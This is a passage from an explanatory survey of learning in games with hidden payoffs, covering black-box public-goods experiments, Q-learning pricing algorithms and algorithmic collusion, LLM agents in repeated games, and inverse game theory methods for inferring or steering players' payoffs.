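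For each coin they contributed, participants got back either 0.4 or 1.6 coins. They earned most by giving nothing when the return was 0.4 and everything when it was 1.6, whatever the others did. But in the main condition, they knew only that they could put coins into a "black box" and that it would give back some number of coins, determined partly at random. In other conditions, they knew the rules and saw the group's contributions, and in some cases everyone's earnings.

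The table shows what people did in the eight sessions that began with the black box, depending on what had just happened to their payoff.

| | Payoff fell | Payoff stayed the same or rose |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the same contribution | 23% | 33% |
| Average size of a change, in coins | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| Standard deviation of changes, in coins | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| After a change, went back to the earlier contribution | 21% | 8% |

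People also tended to reverse changes that had turned out badly. After raising their contribution, they next cut it by 6.5 coins on average if their payoff had fallen, but by only 1.6 if it had stayed the same or risen.

These habits are part of completely uncoupled rules such as Young's trial-and-error learning. Under that rule, players mostly repeat an action while their payoff holds steady, occasionally try another, and keep the new action only if it pays more. If their payoff falls when they haven't changed their action, they choose a new one at random. The experiment supports the individual habits but not any particular rule, because Nax and colleagues didn't fit a complete model or compare it with others.

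When the multiplier was low, contributions started out nearly random and fell towards zero in every condition. When it was high, some people learned to contribute everything and others never did. People learned this most slowly in the black-box condition, and those who knew the rules contributed more.

One possible reason is that other people's contributions make payoffs noisier when the multiplier is high. Contributing one more coin lowers a person's own payoff by 0.6 in the first game and raises it by 0.6 in the second, so the signal is equally strong in both. But each coin that somebody else contributes adds 0.4 in the first game and 1.6 in the second, so the noise is four times as large in the second. Nax and colleagues also suggest that variable payoffs slowed learning, though they left testing this to later work.

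With a low multiplier, contributions in the black box fell much as they do in ordinary experiments, even though people didn't know that anybody else was involved. The decline in ordinary experiments therefore may not mean that generous people lose patience with selfish ones. Burton-Chellew and West's later paper, *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation across 237 public-goods games*, extends the argument to a large collection of experiments.

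People who knew all the rules showed the same habits, though mostly more weakly. Participants who have the information to use a belief-based strategy may still go by whether their last change paid off.

More information can also speed up learning. In market entry games, each player decides whether to join a market that has room for only some of them. *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) shows that learning models predict an eventual split between players who always enter and players who never do. People reach this split faster when they have more information.

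In 2001, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey hid still more in a condition called "Playing in the Dark", in which people didn't see even their own payoffs. Their experiments covered many games, including versions of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and also had conditions with full and partial payoff information. But they didn't report how often people chose each action, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2024 results, as Alshaikhmubarak and colleagues note in their supplement.

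### When one player knows more

In *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho replace the fully rational players of the reputation models with players who differ in foresight. Short-lived players learn from experience. Some long-lived players do the same without looking ahead, while others foresee how the short-lived players will learn and deliberately teach them. This model predicts choices in experiments on trust and market entry better than the standard equilibrium models do. Apparently, people can build reputations without everyone doing the Bayesian calculations in Kreps and Wilson's theory.

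In *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, McDaniel (2011) had two people decide whether to enter a market whose payoffs formed either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and only one of them knew which. Being able to send the other player an unverifiable message helped the informed player only when the payoffs carried little risk.

### Are people playing the game on the screen?

All these experiments pay in money, which isn't the same as payoffs in the game-theoretic sense. Someone who dislikes earning more than a partner has different payoffs from the amounts shown on the screen, and the partner can't know this. So even in the "full information" conditions, people see each other's earnings but not each other's preferences.

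Kauffeldt and Rau, in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more Nash equilibrium play?*, first asked participants to rank the possible combinations of earnings. They used these rankings, rather than the earnings themselves, to find the game's equilibria, and told some participants how their opponents ranked the outcomes. These participants were significantly more likely to play equilibrium strategies.

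Even so, Nash strategies were less common than two simpler ones: choosing the action with the highest minimum payoff, or the one with the highest maximum payoff. In the stag hunt above, Y has the higher minimum (5 instead of 1) and X has the higher maximum (11 instead of 9). A player can use either strategy without knowing anything about the opponent, so some people may behave the same way whether or not they can see the opponent's payoffs.

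The sums are also small. In the black-box experiment, a person who put all 40 coins into the fund when the multiplier was low lost 24 coins, or 3.6 pence. In the market experiment, two firms that colluded perfectly for a whole block each earned $3.48 more than they would have at the Nash equilibrium, for nearly half an hour's work. A participant might reasonably decide that working out the payoff function isn't worth the effort, whereas a real firm with millions at stake could hire somebody to do it.

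## How do learning algorithms behave when they are not told the payoffs?

Many firms now leave pricing to software, which may have as little information about its payoffs as the participants in the black-box experiment had. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete in simulated markets. The programs were given no information about how demand worked or what their rivals earned, and they couldn't communicate. They still learned to charge well above the competitive price and only somewhat less than a monopolist would.

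### Learning prices by trial and error

The programs used Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989. Each program keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of what it will earn, now and later, by charging price a in situation s. The situation consists of the prices that all the firms charged recently. After earning a profit π, the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · (highest Q in the next situation)].

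Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profits. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimated value, but sometimes picks one at random to learn more about it.

Learning this way is slow. If two firms have 15 possible prices each and remember only the last round, each table has 3,375 entries, and a program updates one per round. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down, although prices began to rise much earlier. Settling down would take centuries with one price change a day, or several months with one a minute.

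Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. Prices were lower with more firms, but still substantially above the competitive level with three or four. They also stayed high when the firms differed or demand varied at random. When one program undercut the other, prices were low for a limited period, and then both programs gradually returned to high prices.

Economists often reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding and punishing one another in this way, so high prices alone don't prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs chose quantities. Programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, and so couldn't punish anyone, restricted output even more than the others did. They may have failed to learn that producing more would raise their profits.

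### What would another price have earned?

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) shows how such a failure can happen. In its simplest market, two firms sell the same product, which costs them 2 per unit. Buyers want one unit in total at any price up to 10, and choose the cheaper seller. Each firm's price is set by a learning program that ignores future profits. Programs that learned only from the price they charged settled on prices well above cost. Others also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and quickly reached the Nash equilibrium, just above 2.

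A version with only two prices, 9 and 10, shows why. If both firms charge 10 and split the sale, each earns 4. If both charge 9, each earns 3.5. A firm that charges 9 while the other charges 10 earns 7, and the other earns nothing. Suppose both programs start with estimates of 4 for a price of 10 and 3.5 for a price of 9. Both charge 10 and earn 4, which matches their estimate and gives them no information about 9, so they charge 10 forever unless they experiment.

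Now suppose each program also updates its estimate for the price it didn't charge, with α = 0.1:

| Round | Price both charge | Estimate for 10 afterwards | Estimate for 9 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.60 | 4.10 |
| 4 | 9 | 3.24 | 4.04 |

After two rounds, each program estimates that undercutting earns more. Once both charge 9, a price of 10 would earn nothing, so they don't go back. If they could choose lower prices, they would keep undercutting each other until the price was close to cost.

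*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) proves a result of this kind for two prices. If both programs update both estimates, they end up at the low price wherever they start. If they update only the estimate for the price they charge, their behaviour can become linked by accident, which the paper calls "spontaneous coupling". Suppose both programs have charged 9 for a while, and each has an old estimate of 3.7 for charging 10. When their estimates for 9 fall below 3.7, both try 10 at about the same time, earn 4 and keep charging 10.

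Asker and colleagues found that random experiments had only limited success in reducing prices, even though they should reveal that undercutting is profitable. Basic economic reasoning lowered prices far more. If a program is told that demand falls as price rises, then after selling nothing at 8 it can also lower its estimates for 9 and 10, since it would have sold nothing at those prices either. It doesn't need the demand curve or the rival's price to do this. Competition also reduced prices, since five firms that ignored the future rarely settled far above the competitive price.

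The same distinction matters in auctions. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found that Q-learning bidders don't collude if they see the previous round's highest bid and use it to calculate what other bids would have earned. For example, a losing bidder who values the prize at 10 and learns that the winner bid 4 can work out that a bid of 5 would have earned 5.

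Programs that value future profits and remember the last round's prices can end up charging more than the competitive price, even if they calculate what every price would have earned. Asker and colleagues found that these programs still charged significantly less than programs that learned only from the prices they had charged, which often reached the monopoly price. They also ran programs that couldn't respond to past prices, and so couldn't punish a rival, and they conclude from the comparison that much of the price increase had nothing to do with punishment. So even where programs punish price cuts, as in Calvano's markets, punishment may not account for all of the increase.

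### Collusion or a failure to learn?

Later work has clarified this question but not settled it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between "genuine" collusion, which rests on rewards and punishments, and "spurious" collusion, in which programs fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. It also proves that Q-learning can lock in high prices for any number of firms and any finite list of prices, and gives conditions under which these prices last after the programs stop experimenting and a minimum probability that they will emerge.

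*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that broad families of reasonable algorithms can reach high prices without using threats, and that spurious collusion therefore need not disappear as firms buy better software.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017, and linked its adoption to higher margins in concentrated markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most simulations use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. The paper also cites simulations in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough didn't collude, which suggests that collusion depends heavily on how much and when the programs experiment.

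*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports less collusion when two simulated Q-learning firms change their prices at random times than when they always change them together. The two-price example suggests why. A program that tries 10 while the other is still charging 9 earns nothing, so it lowers its estimate for 10. Collusion is more likely when programs can detect and react to a rival's current price. The paper concludes that fears of algorithmic collusion may be exaggerated where rivals' prices are hard to observe and firms can't easily coordinate the timing of their price changes.

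Hartline argues that regret can help us understand and regulate this kind of collusion. In the two-price example, a firm that always charges 10 earns 4 per round, but would have earned 7 by always charging 9 against the same rival. Its regret is therefore 3 per round, whether it is colluding or has failed to learn. A regulator who could estimate demand might measure this regret without deciding which explanation was right.

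Some low-regret rules would be unsuitable, however. Hartline notes that a rival can sometimes manipulate a rule that leads only to coarse correlated equilibrium and earn more than it could by publicly committing to a strategy. Rules with the stronger guarantee that leads to correlated equilibrium don't allow this.

### Language models that guess the payoffs

Q-learning programs start with no knowledge of how markets work, whereas a language model has learned from a large amount of text and may recognize a rival's strategy after a few rounds. Kang cites studies in which language-model agents also reached prices above the competitive level, but the results depended on how the researchers worded the instructions and on whether the agents could communicate.

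*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a "black-box" setting in which agents see only aggregate information about the market, not how many opponents they have or what each one does. The paper uses the agents' written reasoning and choices to construct equations for how they adapt. In these equations, an agent reacts to whether its opponents' behaviour is above or below the level it would expect if they were cooperating. The black-box setting hides opponents' actions, which is a different problem from hiding the payoffs.

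Kang hides the payoffs themselves. Each agent sees everyone's actions and receives its own payoff with some random noise added. Before every move, it does three things:

1. It picks a strategy that the opponent might be using, at random, with probabilities that depend on how well each strategy fits past play.
2. It picks a possible table of its own payoffs in the same way, based on the payoffs it has received.
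3. It finds the best plan for the rest of the game if both guesses are right, and plays the first action of that plan.

A fully rational player would instead weigh all the possibilities at once. Kang uses random guesses because language models don't reliably choose the best action for the beliefs they state, and their choices are partly random.

The cost of guessing is small once the agent is nearly sure. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the plan falls short of the best one, given the agent's beliefs, by at most

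1 − Σ p²,

where p is the probability of each combination of strategy and payoff table, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose the agent has two candidate strategies and two candidate tables, and is 90% sure of one of each. The limit is then about 0.33. If it is 99% sure of each, the limit is about 0.04.

Kang proves that such agents approach equilibrium under certain conditions. For any ε above zero, play almost surely reaches a point after which it stays within ε of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. In this approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by deviating. The agents need no extra training to play games, and they don't have to learn each other's payoffs.

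The theorem requires strong conditions. Each agent has a finite list of strategies that the opponent might use and a finite list of possible payoff tables, and the true strategy and the true payoff table must be on these lists. The agent must know how the noise is distributed, and play must eventually rule out any wrong guess that would change the value of its plans. Agents must also carry out the plans they choose. The theorem excludes Norman's MM* games, such as matching pennies.

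### Five games with hidden payoffs

Kang tested the method with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model. Two copies of the model played each other in five games, with 20 runs per game. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, and from round 200 on, each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another.

The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game in which the players prefer different ways of matching, and three small economic models. In the first model, two brands decide when to hold promotions. In the second, a helper supports someone who may or may not work. In the third, a seller chooses a product's quality before knowing whether the buyer will buy it.

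For each game, Kang prescribed a cooperative path and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow the corresponding strategy. One group chose actions directly, with the model's usual reasoning switched off. Another predicted the opponent's next action, then chose a response. A third used Kang's sampling method. The table shows how often both players' actions matched the prescribed path in rounds 190 to 200.

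| Game | Prescribed path | Sampling, payoffs known | Direct choice, payoffs hidden | Prediction first, payoffs hidden | Sampling, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Match in a set pattern | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotions | Take turns to hold one | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Helper and recipient | Help and work | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
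| Seller and buyer | High quality and buy | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

With known payoffs, the two simpler methods scored 0% in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, one would expect this from agents that consider only the current round.

The simpler methods did much better on a looser measure, which counted any action pair on the prescribed path or in an equilibrium of the stage game. With hidden payoffs, direct choice scored 69.1% to 100%, prediction first 60% to 100%, and sampling 90.5% to 100%. These methods could often reach some equilibrium, but not one that depends on the threat of future punishment.

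Hiding the payoffs clearly made the sampling method less reliable, but the averages don't show how. A score of 75% could mean that agents left the path in a quarter of the rounds in every run, or that 5 of the 20 runs failed completely. In the second case, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

### How much did the language model learn?

In the sampling method, ordinary code simulates the candidate strategies and chooses the action. When payoffs are hidden, code also updates the probabilities of the payoff tables. The model at most names the opponent's strategy from a list, and its instructions include the line "Strongly expect Player A to play with strategy", followed by the name of the prescribed one. The experiment therefore shows that this combination of model and code can keep to a suggested path, but not whether the model would find the path itself,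 or how well it would do if it could reason freely and then choose its own actions.

The agents also started with a lot of information about their payoffs. For each combination of actions, they considered nine possible average payoffs, spaced half a standard deviation of the noise apart, with the true one in the middle. If an agent gave all nine equal weight, its average guess would be exactly right before the first round, even though there were 6,561 possible payoff tables for a game with four combinations and about 387 million for the promotions game, which has nine.

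An agent needs to see a combination about 37 times to reach odds of 100 to 1 against a neighbouring value. Combinations on the prescribed path recur often enough for this, but two players who always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma never see the payoff from betrayal. Kang says that agents needn't learn payoffs that don't affect their decisions, but the payoff from betrayal does affect them. An agent that guesses too high may try betrayal and correct its guess, but it will never correct a guess that is too low, just as the two firms never learned their demand.

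A similar problem arises with the opponent's strategy. If both players keep cooperating, neither can tell whether the other would always cooperate or would stop after a betrayal. A player would gain by betraying an opponent who always cooperates. Kang therefore leaves "always cooperate" off the list of eight strategies used to check that agents can identify the right one. The other seven are simple patterns that the opponent's actions would contradict within four rounds.

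That check also assumes that the opponent is following the prescribed strategy. In the experiment, the opponent is another agent that makes guesses and revises its plan every round, so its actual strategy isn't one of the eight simple strategies on the list. Nachbar found the same kind of mismatch in rational learning. Two copies of the same agent, told to expect the same path, may still cooperate. An opponent that had a different list or tried to exploit the agent would be a harder test.

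The theorem is compatible with Foster and Young's impossibility result because Kang's lists of possible payoffs are finite and include the exact true values. If a true payoff fell between two values on the list, an agent would at best settle on one of the nearest values, as in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Such a small error would rarely change the best action in a coordination game, but it might in matching pennies.

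## Can payoffs be worked out from how players behave?

An outside observer can watch how players behave and try to work out which payoffs would explain it, an approach called inverse game theory. Unlike Kang's agents, the observer usually has no list of possible payoffs that includes the true ones. If the approach works, the observer can learn the payoffs instead of assuming them.

### What choices can reveal

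Suppose Mattie buys parts from Rowena and Colin, and wants to learn Rowena's payoffs from the threads she cuts. In the original bolts and nuts table, coarse earns Rowena 2 more than fine if Colin cuts coarse, and 1 less if he cuts fine. Her choice depends only on these differences, provided she isn't trying to influence Colin. So she would behave the same if she also received 3 whenever Colin cut fine, whatever she cut herself. But she would then earn 4 when both cut fine and 2 when both cut coarse, instead of 1 and 2. Mattie therefore can't tell from Rowena's choices which of the two matching equilibria Rowena prefers.

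Mattie also learns only about situations that come up. If Rowena and Colin always cut coarse, Mattie can infer that coarse is Rowena's better reply when Colin cuts coarse, but not how she would reply if he cut fine.

Even someone who knew Rowena's best response to every possible belief about Colin might not be able to predict how she would react to a new incentive. Here are two possible versions of her payoffs:

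| | Version 1, Colin: coarse | Version 1, Colin: fine | Version 2, Colin: coarse | Version 2, Colin: fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: coarse** | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Rowena: fine** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

In both versions, Rowena should cut coarse if she thinks the probability that Colin will cut coarse is above 1/3. If Colin always cuts coarse and Mattie offers Rowena a bonus of 1 for cutting fine, Rowena still earns more from coarse in version 1 (2 rather than 1), but she switches to fine in version 2 because it earns her 1 rather than 0.5.

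### Inference from equilibrium

In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) assume that the observed play is a correlated equilibrium, in which no player who is told only their own action would gain by deviating. The conditions for such an equilibrium are inequalities that multiply the probabilities of outcomes by differences in payoffs. An analyst can solve these inequalities for the probabilities if the payoffs are known, or for the payoffs if the probabilities have been observed.

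For example, suppose Mattie sees Rowena and Colin choose independently, each cutting coarse a third of the time. If this is an equilibrium, Rowena must be indifferent between the threads. So 1/3 of what she gains by matching coarse must equal 2/3 of what she gains by matching fine, which means the first gain is twice the second. Mattie can work out this ratio of Rowena's gains from Colin's frequencies, but she can't work out how large either gain is.

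Both gains could even be zero, since any behaviour is an equilibrium among players who don't care what happens. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude this case by requiring each player's payoff numbers to add up to 1. This requirement sets the scale by convention, so it doesn't help Mattie decide how large a bonus to offer.

With many players, the payoff table is too large to write down, but a few numbers may be enough to describe it. For example, a driver's payoff may depend only on how many other cars use each road. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that if the analyst knows this structure, a computer can find payoffs that fit the players' behavior in a time that grows only as a power of the number of players. Explaining a Nash equilibrium in this way is easier than predicting one, which is hard even in some two-player games. If the analyst must also work out who affects whom, the problem is NP-hard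 in general, so it is widely believed to have no fast general solution.

The weak point in inferring payoffs from behavior is the assumption that players are in equilibrium. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) find in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* that a standard family of methods based on this assumption produces degenerate estimates when the data are noisy or inconsistent. They instead choose the payoffs that minimize the total amount players could have gained by deviating. This method remained accurate in their simulations of firms competing in quantities.

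### Inference from low regret

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that players have low regret, not that they are in equilibrium. A player has low regret if playing the same action every time would not have earned them much more, whichever action that was. They study auctions for advertising space next to search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and higher bids bring better positions and more clicks. The search company sees every bid but doesn't know v, the value of a click to the advertiser.

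For any fixed bid b, let ΔP(b) be the number of extra clicks it would have brought, compared with the advertiser's actual bids, and ΔC(b) the extra cost. If the advertiser's regret is at most ε, then

v · ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε for every b.

A bid that would have brought more clicks therefore puts an upper limit on v, and one that would have brought fewer puts a lower limit on it. Suppose an advertiser varied its bids and had these alternatives:

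| Bids | Clicks per day | Cost per day | What it implies about v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 100 | $100 | |
| Always low | 80 | $64 | At least 1.80 − ε/20 |
| Always medium | 110 | $115 | At most 1.50 + ε/10 |
| Always high | 120 | $150 | At most 2.50 + ε/20 |

If ε is zero, no value of v satisfies all three conditions, so the advertiser can't have been bidding perfectly. The smallest regret that satisfies them is $2 a day, with a click worth $1.70. If the analyst allows a regret of $5 a day, a click could be worth anything from $1.55 to $2.00. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) uses the value with the smallest regret as its estimate. Only one of the 120 bidders in its experiment had more than one such value.

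Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to Microsoft's ad auctions and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% less than a click was worth to them. In each account, some of the advertisements had almost no regret, as they would in equilibrium. Most had regret well above zero, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them.

The weaker assumption of low regret requires hardly any more data. Under the mildest smoothness conditions that Nekipelov and colleagues consider, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of auctions, almost as fast as in earlier work that assumed equilibrium. Low regret also seems to describe advertisers better. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) finds that on Microsoft's data, methods based on low regret predicted bids better than methods that assume a best response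 at every step.

### Paying players to reveal a difference

An observer who can also pay the players can measure payoff differences directly. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Colin's thread is fixed, and cutting coarse earns Rowena 0.37 more than cutting fine. Mattie doesn't know the difference. To find it, she repeatedly offers Rowena a payment for cutting fine and watches what Rowena does, setting each offer halfway between the limits she has found so far.

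| Offer for fine | Rowena cuts | The difference must be between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fine | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Coarse | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Fine | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Coarse | 0.3125 and 0.375 |
| 0.344 | Coarse | 0.344 and 0.375 |
| 0.359 | Coarse | 0.359 and 0.375 |
| 0.367 | Coarse | 0.367 and 0.375 |

After seven offers, Mattie knows the difference to within 0.01. But this works only if Rowena responds immediately to each offer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, point out that a player who learns from experience may still be responding to earlier offers. Suppose Rowena chooses the thread that would have earned more in total so far, and Mattie offers 0.5 for 1,000 rounds. Fine's total is then 130 higher. If Mattie lowers the offer to 0.25, coarse earns 0.12 more per round than fine, so Rowena keeps cutting fine for over 1,000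 more rounds. Mattie might wrongly conclude that the difference is less than 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by changing the payments slightly after every round. Mattie starts by paying 1 for either thread. Whenever Rowena cuts coarse, Mattie lowers the payment for coarse slightly and raises the payment for fine by the same amount. Whenever Rowena cuts fine, Mattie does the opposite. Over many rounds, the payments average about 0.815 for coarse and 1.185 for fine, and the difference is the 0.37 Mattie wanted to know.

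The method treats Rowena and Mattie as opponents in a zero-sum game, in which Rowena tries to raise her total earnings and Mattie tries to keep them down. Mattie adjusts her offers by a low-regret rule too, which she can follow without knowing Rowena's payoffs. As in other zero-sum games between low-regret players, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. At equilibrium, the payments must exactly cancel the difference between the threads, since otherwise Rowena could earn more by choosing the better one. Old offers do no harm because the argument uses only averages over the whole run.

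Rowena's payoffs also depend on which thread Colin cuts, so Mattie signals to Colin which one to cut and pays him 2 for obeying. His payoffs differ by at most 1, so obeying is always better for him by at least 1. Mattie measures the difference between Rowena's payoffs from the two threads while Colin cuts coarse, then while he cuts fine, and then swaps their roles. By paying the players to try every combination, she can learn about those that never come up when an observer only watches.

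### What the measurement costs

To measure every difference to within e, Zhang and colleagues' method needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/e² times some power of the number of action combinations. Under any method, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to 1/e². Suppose a player's regret can reach C√T after T rounds, or C/√T per round. She could then act as if her payoffs were different by half the per-round amount and stay within the limit. Nobody could tell her apart from a player who really had those payoffs, so an accuracy of e requires at least C²/(4e²) rounds. If C is 1, that is 25 rounds for an accuracy of 0.1, 2,500 for 0.01 and 250,000 for 0.001. The smallest possible total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

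In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) return to the simpler idea of narrowing a range. They give every test a new label and assume that players learn separately under each label, so old offers don't affect new tests. A player who is nearly indifferent may give no clear answer, so each step tests two offers, one on each side of the middle of the range. At least one of them must be far enough from the true difference to get a clear answer, and that answer removes at least a sixth of the range.

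If C is 1, the first step tests offers of 0.25 and 0.75 for 256 rounds each. Each time the range halves, the tests must be four times as long, because a smaller difference takes longer to show up in the player's choices. The last few tests therefore take most of the time, and the total is again proportional to 1/e².

Yorulmaz and Başar extend the method to games with several moves, in which the observer sees only what happened in each round. In poker, for example, an observer may see a player fold without learning how that player would have responded to a smaller bet. The observer pays the players to follow a fixed plan everywhere except at the decision being tested. If the others depart from the plan, the observer pays the tested player extra so that the others' mistakes don't distort the result. Decisions that rarely come up take more rounds to study. If play reaches a decision only one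 time in ten, the limit they prove on the number of rounds is about 100 times as high.

### Steering players whose payoffs are unknown

Someone who has measured the players' payoffs can use them to steer play towards a preferred outcome. In Zhang and colleagues' method, Mattie first measures the payoffs, then recommends actions and pays players enough to make following her recommendations worthwhile. She must add a little to each payment to allow for errors in her estimates. After T rounds, her average result falls short of the best she could have achieved by an amount that shrinks like 1/T^(1/4). That benchmark can include permanent payments if they are worth their cost.

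Yorulmaz and Başar's method measures payoffs while steering play. It uses about T^(3/4) of the first T rounds for measurement, or about 1,000 of the first 10,000. In the other rounds, it recommends actions based on the best estimates so far. With high probability, play approaches the recommendations, and the average result approaches the best correlated equilibrium for the person steering. Both gaps shrink at a rate of about 1/T^(1/4), so halving either one takes about 16 times as many rounds. Total payments keep growing, but the average payment falls at a slower rate of about 1/T^(1/8), so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds.

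They tested the method on simulated players in a small version of poker and in a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag earn 1 each, but against an opponent equally likely to choose either animal, hunting stag earns 0.5 on average and hunting hare earns 0.65. The players began to follow the recommendations after the first few rounds, and the recommendations then moved gradually towards both hunting stag. This was a fairly easy case, because that outcome was best for everyone and was already an equilibrium without any payments.

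### When is an estimate good enough to act on?

Estimated payoffs may explain everything a player has done and still lead to bad decisions. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, judge an estimate by how much someone loses by acting on it. In their model, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. One of their examples is a wildlife agency that must choose where to send its rangers without knowing what the poachers want.

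Suppose the rangers always divide their time equally between a northern and a southern site, and the poachers do the same. The poachers may be avoiding the rangers, or they may be following them to find the animals. As long as both sites get the same number of patrols, the two kinds of poacher behave identically. But if the agency wants to keep poachers out of the north, it should send every patrol north if they avoid rangers and south if they follow them. A wrong guess gives the worst possible result, and more data from the same patrols wouldn't help. Unequal patrols wouldn't settle the question by themselves either if the agency doesn't know which site has more animals.

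Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games this happens whichever single policy the leader uses. In their method, the leader keeps changing policy, each time choosing the one expected to reveal most about the payoffs that are still uncertain. After K observations, the loss from acting on the estimate is of order 1/√K, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. In simulations of patrols and poachers, the method roughly matched or improved on all the alternatives they tried.

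The method relies on the follower's making mistakes. A player who always chooses the better action reveals only which one it is, but one who sometimes chooses the worse action also reveals how close they are. In Bergerault and colleagues' model, the odds of choosing one action over another are

e^(η × difference in payoffs),

where η measures how consistently the follower chooses the better action. If η is 5 and the difference is 0.37, the follower chooses the better action 86% of the time, and an observer can work backwards from the 86% to the 0.37. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, prove that this kind of noise makes a follower's payoffs easier to learn.

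However, the observer has to know η. If η were 2.5, the same 86% would imply a difference of 0.74. Choices alone still don't determine the scale of the payoffs, so the analyst here sets it by assuming how careless the follower is.

### Players who know they are being studied

The most serious objection to all these methods is that a player who looks ahead may mislead on purpose. Suppose Rowena knows how Mattie chooses her offers and acts as if the difference were 0.6 instead of 0.37. She refuses 0.5, accepts Mattie's next offer of 0.75, and then accepts 0.625. After six offers, Mattie thinks the difference is between 0.594 and 0.609. Rowena has earned 0.87 more than she would have without any offers, compared with 0.135 more if she had answered honestly. If Mattie then pays her just enough to cut fine every month, Rowena will collect about 0.6 a month instead of 0.37.

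Zhang and colleagues, and Yorulmaz and Başar, rule this out by assuming that players have low regret under each signal or label separately. If Mattie repeats the offer of 0.5 under a single label, each refusal adds 0.13 to Rowena's regret. If her regret after N rounds can't exceed √N, she can refuse at most 59 times in a row. Low regret over the whole game wouldn't be enough, because gains under one label could offset losses under another.

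This assumption suits software that applies a standard learning rule to each label separately. It suits a firm less well if the firm knows its customer will use the results to set next year's prices. Such a firm could also choose software that misleads the customer. Yorulmaz and Başar leave the use of a more standard assumption to future work. Bergerault and colleagues similarly assume that the follower responds to each policy as if it were the last.

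Players can mislead an observer without meaning to. In the earlier pricing example, two firms always charge 10 for a product that costs them 2. An analyst who assumed that they had no regret would conclude that the product costs them at least 8, because only then would undercutting by 1 bring no gain. The analyst would mistake collusion, or a failure to learn, for high costs.

Mattie could make lying less attractive by drawing all her offers at random beforehand, so that Rowena's answers didn't affect them. During the study, Rowena would then only lose money by refusing a good offer. But if Mattie planned to use the results to set later payments, Rowena would still have a reason to exaggerate.
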